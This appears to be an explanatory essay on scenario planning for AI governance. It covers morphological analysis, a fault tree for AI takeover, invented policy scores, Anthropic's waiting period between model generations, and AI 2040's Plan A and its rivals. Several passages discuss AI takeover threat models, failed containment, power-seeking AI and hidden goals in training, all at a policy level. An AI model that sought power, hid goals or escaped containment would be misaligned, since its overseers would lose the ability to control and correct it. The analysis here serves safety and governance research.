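The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, built its five scenarios using *morphological analysis*, a method that can combine many uncertainties at once, rather than the four-square grid. Planners list the uncertainties and the possible values of each, form every combination, discard those that make no sense and group the rest. The grid is mainly a guide for readers, and it has too few squares to give each scenario its own.

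The team began with 25 candidate factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions. These include whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether one developer is a year ahead of all others, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement to restrict AI development. The nine questions have 512 (2⁹) possible sets of answers. The team then looked for pairs of answers that were inconsistent. For example, it assumed that the US and China would not start an all-out AI race unless AI could automate research. That rule alone removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total.

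The team sorted the remaining combinations into about ten story outlines, which 20 outside experts helped revise. The first version of Arms Race ended in open conflict, but some experts thought a long, tense rivalry was also plausible, so the final version has both endings. The team decided not to give the scenarios probabilities because it wanted policymakers to take each one seriously.

Of the nine questions, only the one about automated research corresponds to a pathway to an advanced planner. The others don't distinguish between a planner trained as one model, a planner assembled from parts, and a new kind of AI. The set is therefore better suited to questions about treaties and competition than to deciding where a safety inspector should look.

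### Fifteen million futures

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used the same method on a larger scale. They described the future of AI along 14 dimensions, such as the speed of takeoff, the type of organisation that develops advanced AI first and the strength of international governance. Four dimensions have four possible conditions each and ten have three, which gives

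4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544

combinations. The paper gives the number of conditions as 47, but these add up to 46, which is also the number its appendix defines.

Nobody could judge 15 million futures one by one, so the researchers asked people to rate each condition separately. They approached AI companies, safety organisations, machine-learning researchers, risk analysts and online forums. They received 79 completed surveys about how likely the conditions were and 42 about how large their impact would be. Ratings from respondents with only a basic knowledge of the subject varied much more than those from experts.

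The researchers then scored pairs of conditions by averaging their ratings. Human-level AI was rated 0.74 for impact and 0.51 for likelihood, and a competitive, moderately fast takeoff was rated 0.50 for impact and 0.55 for likelihood. The pair therefore scored 0.62 for impact and 0.53 for likelihood. A clustering algorithm sorted 1,120 such pairs into four groups with similar scores, and the researchers wrote a future scenario for each group.

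| Future | What happens | Arrival of advanced AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward and progress is slow | After about 2062 | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | Large companies gain power over governments | 2042–2062 | Society can't keep up |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | General ability emerges from many connected agents | 2042–2062 | Many agents with the wrong goals |
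| Emergence | A secret project in an arms race makes a sudden leap | Before 2042 | AI that seeks power |

In the 2022 survey, respondents gave a fast takeoff the highest impact of any condition, 0.88, but a likelihood of only 0.45. They rated a network of interacting AI systems (0.66) as more likely than a single human-level AI (0.51), and thought advanced AI was more likely to come from a hybrid of current and new methods (0.72) than from current methods alone (0.50). So far, the most capable systems have been single large models more often than networks. The survey took place before language models could do long tasks.

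The likelihoods for the three possible arrival periods add up to 151 percent because respondents judged each condition separately, so these ratings aren't ordinary probabilities. Averaging them makes the problem worse. If human-level AI and a competitive takeoff were independent, with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.55, both would happen about 28 percent of the time, but averaging gives 53 percent.

An average also doesn't reflect whether two conditions are compatible. "Low capability", meaning AI barely better than in 2022, can't occur with a leap to superintelligence, but the pair still has an average score. Kilian and colleagues say they removed inconsistent pairs, but they kept 1,120, and their 46 conditions form only 981 pairs from different dimensions. Their appendix lists three extra superintelligence scenarios. If these count as one more dimension, the total number of possible pairs is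 1,119, so the researchers probably removed little except duplicates and pairs within a single dimension.

The four futures are therefore partly a ranking by severity. For instance, Emergence takes place outside the West, and respondents had rated the impact of advanced AI from the Asia-Pacific region at 0.66, compared with 0.20 for the US and Europe. Convergence Analysis credits the study with reducing a huge number of combinations to a few that people can think about, but warns that the results can predict events only as well as the experts can.

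### Fault trees

Engineers who study nuclear reactors often start with an accident and work backwards. A *fault tree* puts the accident at the top and shows which combinations of events could cause it. Some branches need every event below them to happen, while others need only one. In 2016 the risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI. They focused on AI that becomes superintelligent by improving itself, and marked where people could intervene.

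A small tree with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose a takeover requires a sufficiently powerful AI, bad goals and a failure of containment. The powerful AI could come from automated research, with a 20 percent chance, or from a new kind of AI, with a 10 percent chance. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is 28 percent. With a 50 percent chance of bad goals and a 40 percent chance that containment fails, the risk of takeover is

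0.28 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 5.6 percent.

Blocking the new kind of AI would reduce the risk to 4 percent. Making containment fail half as often would reduce it to 2.8 percent, because containment helps whichever way the AI arises. But the tree can't include a cause that nobody thought of, and it describes only disasters. A policymaker also needs to know what people would lose by blocking a technology that would have been safe.

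### Testing a policy against the set

Katzke calls the uncertainties behind a scenario *strategic parameters*, a term from the governance researcher Matthijs Maas. These are features of the world that determine which policies are necessary or would work, such as how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. Whether a parameter is fixed depends on who is planning. A small country has to accept the world's supply of AI chips as it is, while the US government can change it through export controls.

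Planners should consider parameters together because they can affect one another. Suppose AI could arrive in five years or in twenty, and making it safe could be easy or hard. The extra fifteen years are valuable if safety is hard, but may only delay the cures and wealth AI would bring if safety is easy. Someone who judged the arrival date by itself might always prefer the later one. Convergence Analysis says Hua and Belfield's study of EU competition law had this limitation. Their five parameters allowed 486 combinations, far too many to examine by hand, so they mostly assessed the law against one parameter at a time.

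The table below scores three policies against the four pathways to an advanced planner. The scores are invented and run from 0 (no protection) to 10 (complete protection).

| Policy | Trained into one model | Assembled from parts | AI-driven research | New kind of AI | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit planning ability in large models | 8 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Make new models wait before doing AI research | 2 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
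| Strengthen defences against attacks by any AI | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The wait gives the best protection against AI-driven research and almost none against the other pathways. Stronger defences score between 4 and 5 against every pathway. A government that had no idea which pathway to expect, and wanted above all to avoid the worst result, would choose the defences.

A government with some idea of the odds might choose differently. Suppose it thinks the other three pathways are equally likely. The wait then has a higher expected score than the defences if AI-driven research has more than about a 45 percent chance of being the pathway that matters. So the government only needs to estimate whether that probability is above or below 45 percent. This is why Katzke recommends using scenarios to identify which questions are worth forecasting.

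A real government could also combine policies. If limits and a wait didn't interfere with each other, together they would score at least 8 and 9 in the scenarios where each works best, but only about 2 against a planner assembled from parts. A table like this helps policymakers find such gaps, though its conclusions are only as reliable as the scores.

Someone also has to decide what the scores measure. Many AI safety researchers judge policies by the disasters they prevent. Katzke suggests also judging them by *theories of victory*, which are descriptions of how humanity gets through the arrival of advanced AI safely. In a good theory of victory, that safety has to last. Reducing the risk of catastrophe to 1 percent a year would not be enough, because the risk over a century would still be about 63 percent.

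### Limits on planning ability

Matteucci and colleagues proposed a policy for a world in which companies build AI systems that plan ahead because such systems are useful. Governments could limit how capable AI becomes, limit how much Property X (agency, planning and strategic awareness) it has, or give safety researchers more time.

Testing for these traits would be expensive and intrusive, so a regulator would first look for highly capable systems using signs that are cheaper to check, such as the computing power and data used in training, the electricity a data centre consumes and how closely people supervise the system. The regulator would then test only the systems that stood out. If one scored too high, its developer might have to keep detailed logs and let outsiders try to provoke dangerous behaviour before continuing.

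The regulator would need to be independent and have the power to inspect buildings and interview employees. It couldn't check everything. Matteucci and colleagues compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose few inspectors rely on random samples and remote cameras to monitor nuclear material around the world.

They think society could keep most of the benefits of AI under such a policy, including new drugs, better diagnosis and progress on fusion power. The main losses would be in long-term financial and military planning, and in science that AI conducts by itself. These are among the uses companies and governments want most, so the policy would face strong opposition.

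The policy fits a large model that one company deliberately trains, but a customer could create a planner after the inspection by adding a scaffold to an approved model. The policy might also leave a gap for AI-driven research. In one of the safer futures that Matteucci and colleagues describe, based on Drexler's services, the automated research system can have somewhat more of Property X on the grounds that it has no direct contact with the outside world, even though that system would drive recursive improvement.

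### A wait between models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed US legislation aimed at recursive improvement. It would be based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to control the overall pace of development. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

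Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic has started with 14 days and has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company's waiting period could lengthen over time.

A fixed wait has a larger effect when progress is faster. If each generation of models takes a year to build, a 14-day wait adds about 4 percent to that time. If each takes two months, the same wait adds nearly a quarter. Even if a company's AI researchers became a thousand times faster, the company could go through at most about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait.

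In the simple growth model of recursive improvement, the time software efficiency takes to double can shrink without limit. If each new generation of models brought one doubling, a 90-day wait would prevent this and hold growth to about 16-fold a year, which is still extremely fast. In practice, the wait would slow growth less, because older models could continue research during it and find improvements that didn't need a new generation.

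Critics consider the voluntary version far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that dangerous AI is six generations away once recursive improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 90 days would add about a year and a half, which might be enough to pass a law but probably not to solve a hard scientific problem.

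Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed the proposal as a step in the right direction but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. But China's best models were only about seven months behind America's in mid-2026, so if each 90-day wait set American companies back the full 90 days, a third wait would use up their lead. Lifland therefore wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

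Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The two sides disagree mainly about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe and whether China would agree to a deal. Both questions are strategic parameters in Katzke's sense. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

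### Plan A and its rivals

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, is the most detailed attempt to test a policy by writing a scenario about it. The group recommends that governments adopt a policy called Plan A and predicts, year by year, what might happen if they did. It calls this way of testing a policy "scenario scrutiny", and believes that most proposals for AI policy prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed.

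*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a scenario in which companies would have fully automated AI research in 2030 if nobody had intervened. Instead, the US and China reach a deal in 2029, declare their AI chips and temporarily stop all new training. Development resumes in 2030 under strict rules. Companies must publish nearly all their AI research, which allows dozens of others to catch up and lets outsiders look for hidden goals in a model's training. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, development pauses again until researchers know how to make stronger systems safe. A careful move to superintelligence begins in 2040.

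The deal doesn't require the US and China to trust each other. Inspectors visit data centres, and devices on the chips check that nobody is training a new model. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the US builds its own in Mongolia, so that if the deal collapses, each country can seize or destroy the other's computers without attacking its territory. The lead author, Thomas Larsen, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to slow a change that might otherwise take a single year, so that it takes perhaps a decade.

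The group also compared Plan A with the other ways the US might respond. The table gives co-author Eli Lifland's estimates, except in the last column, which gives the range of views among five of the authors.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
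| B: sabotage China's AI projects to gain time | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland was "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but was confident that Plan A was substantially better than Plans B to D. The authors still thought Plan A was unlikely to happen. By these estimates, replacing the race with Plan A would improve the chance of avoiding takeover by 47 percentage points, compared with 20 for domestic regulation. Campaigning for domestic regulation would therefore be more effective if the same effort raised its chance of adoption more than 2.35 times as much as it raised Plan A's.

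Another alternative, Plan S, would stop the development of stronger AI for at least several years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed such an agreement. A coalition led by the US and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, while people kept using today's safe systems. A complete stop is easier to define and police than a slow advance because nobody has to judge whether the next model is safe enough. But if the agreement broke down after three years, people would have had less help from AI in preparing for the race that followed.

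Both plans depend on tracking chips, so they work best if advanced AI needs a lot of them. Plan A eventually accounts for every company with more than about 2,800 leading chips, but the training run that Byrnes imagines for a brain-like AI would need only about ten chips. Even large projects might escape detection. In the story, each country becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than 1 percent of the world's AI computing power, which on the scenario's own figures would be about 2.8 million chips. A secret project would also need electricity, researchers and years without a leak, and a separate supplement covers such projects.

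### What the set leaves out

The most obvious objection to scenario planning is that what actually happens may not be among the scenarios. One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post complained that its plans omit a US government takeover of the AI companies. Plan B partly covers this, since it merges the leading American projects into one under the president's control, but there the government acts to compete with China. The reader was thinking of a takeover that happens because voters dislike AI companies and candidates compete to sound toughest on them. That could happen even if no politician believed in superintelligence.

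Sometimes planners leave out a future that they consider plausible. The Centre for Future Generations omitted worlds in which anyone can download very powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. It said such worlds weren't unlikely, but misuse was more relevant to policymakers and the set had to stay small. If open models lead to disaster in every scenario where they are powerful, readers could conclude that banning them is wise whatever happens. Planners could reduce this problem by publishing the combinations they rejected and testing their preferred policy against a few of them.

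The choice of questions also reflects the people who choose them. The think tank selected factors for their importance to policy and, to avoid commercial influence, excluded experts with direct ties to industry. Its advisers included Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027* and two people associated with Convergence Analysis. These advisers know the subject well, but their involvement means the best-known scenario sets aren't independent. If several sets treat automated AI research as the turning point, they may agree only because the people who wrote them share ideas.

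### The case for treating AI as normal

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to planning around one dramatic path. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions are slow to adopt new methods even when those methods improve quickly. They expect people to stay in control without drastic measures.

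Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures could do harm. If governments allow only a few companies to build powerful AI, those companies gain a great deal of power, and a flaw in one of their systems could affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm. Examples include stronger cyber defences and better information about how people use AI and how it fails. Such measures are useful whether AI progress is fast or slow.

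Part of this view has held up well, since AI had not greatly affected employment or economic output by mid-2026. But slow adoption by ordinary businesses does not stop a company from using AI for its own research.

The Centre for Future Generations disagrees for another reason. It thinks disruption is likely even if AI progress stops, because wider use of existing systems would be enough to change work and culture. This doesn't settle the disagreement, since electricity changed work and culture too, and the more important question is whether people would have time to adapt.

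Resilience also has limits. In the invented table, stronger defences are the safest choice because they score at least 4 against every pathway. If AI-driven research produced a system able to defeat any defence people could build, the score for that pathway would fall from 5 to 1, and defences would have a worse minimum than limits on planning ability. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system is possible, while the AI Futures Project expects companies to build one within ten years. Scenario planning can't settle that disagreement, but a government could start on both resilience and a waiting period, since they don't conflict.

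### Has it changed any decisions?

Scenario writers have reached powerful people. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, the same month the group published a one-page summary of its policies. Neither Vance's reading nor Kokotajlo's testimony shows that a scenario changed an official's decision.

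The governments of Norway and Britain have both used morphological analysis, Norway for security planning and Britain for a set of AI scenarios for 2030. This shows that officials find the exercise worth doing, but a government can commission scenarios and still follow the policy it already preferred.

Anthropic's waiting period is a real decision that addresses the same danger as *AI 2027*. But Amodei has worked on AI risks since at least 2016 and had other reasons to act, including the speedup Anthropic could see in its own research.

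*AI 2040* may aim for a less direct effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the plan as a floor. When a politician proposes to ban data centres or weaken safety rules to compete with China, voters can ask where the proposal would lead and whether that would be at least as good as Plan A. This kind of influence would be hard to detect, because the politician might never mention the scenario.

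A government could measure fairly cheaply how scenario exercises affect its own officials. It could ask a group of officials to rank several AI policies, randomly assign half the group to a scenario exercise and the other half to an ordinary briefing, and then ask everyone to rank the policies again.
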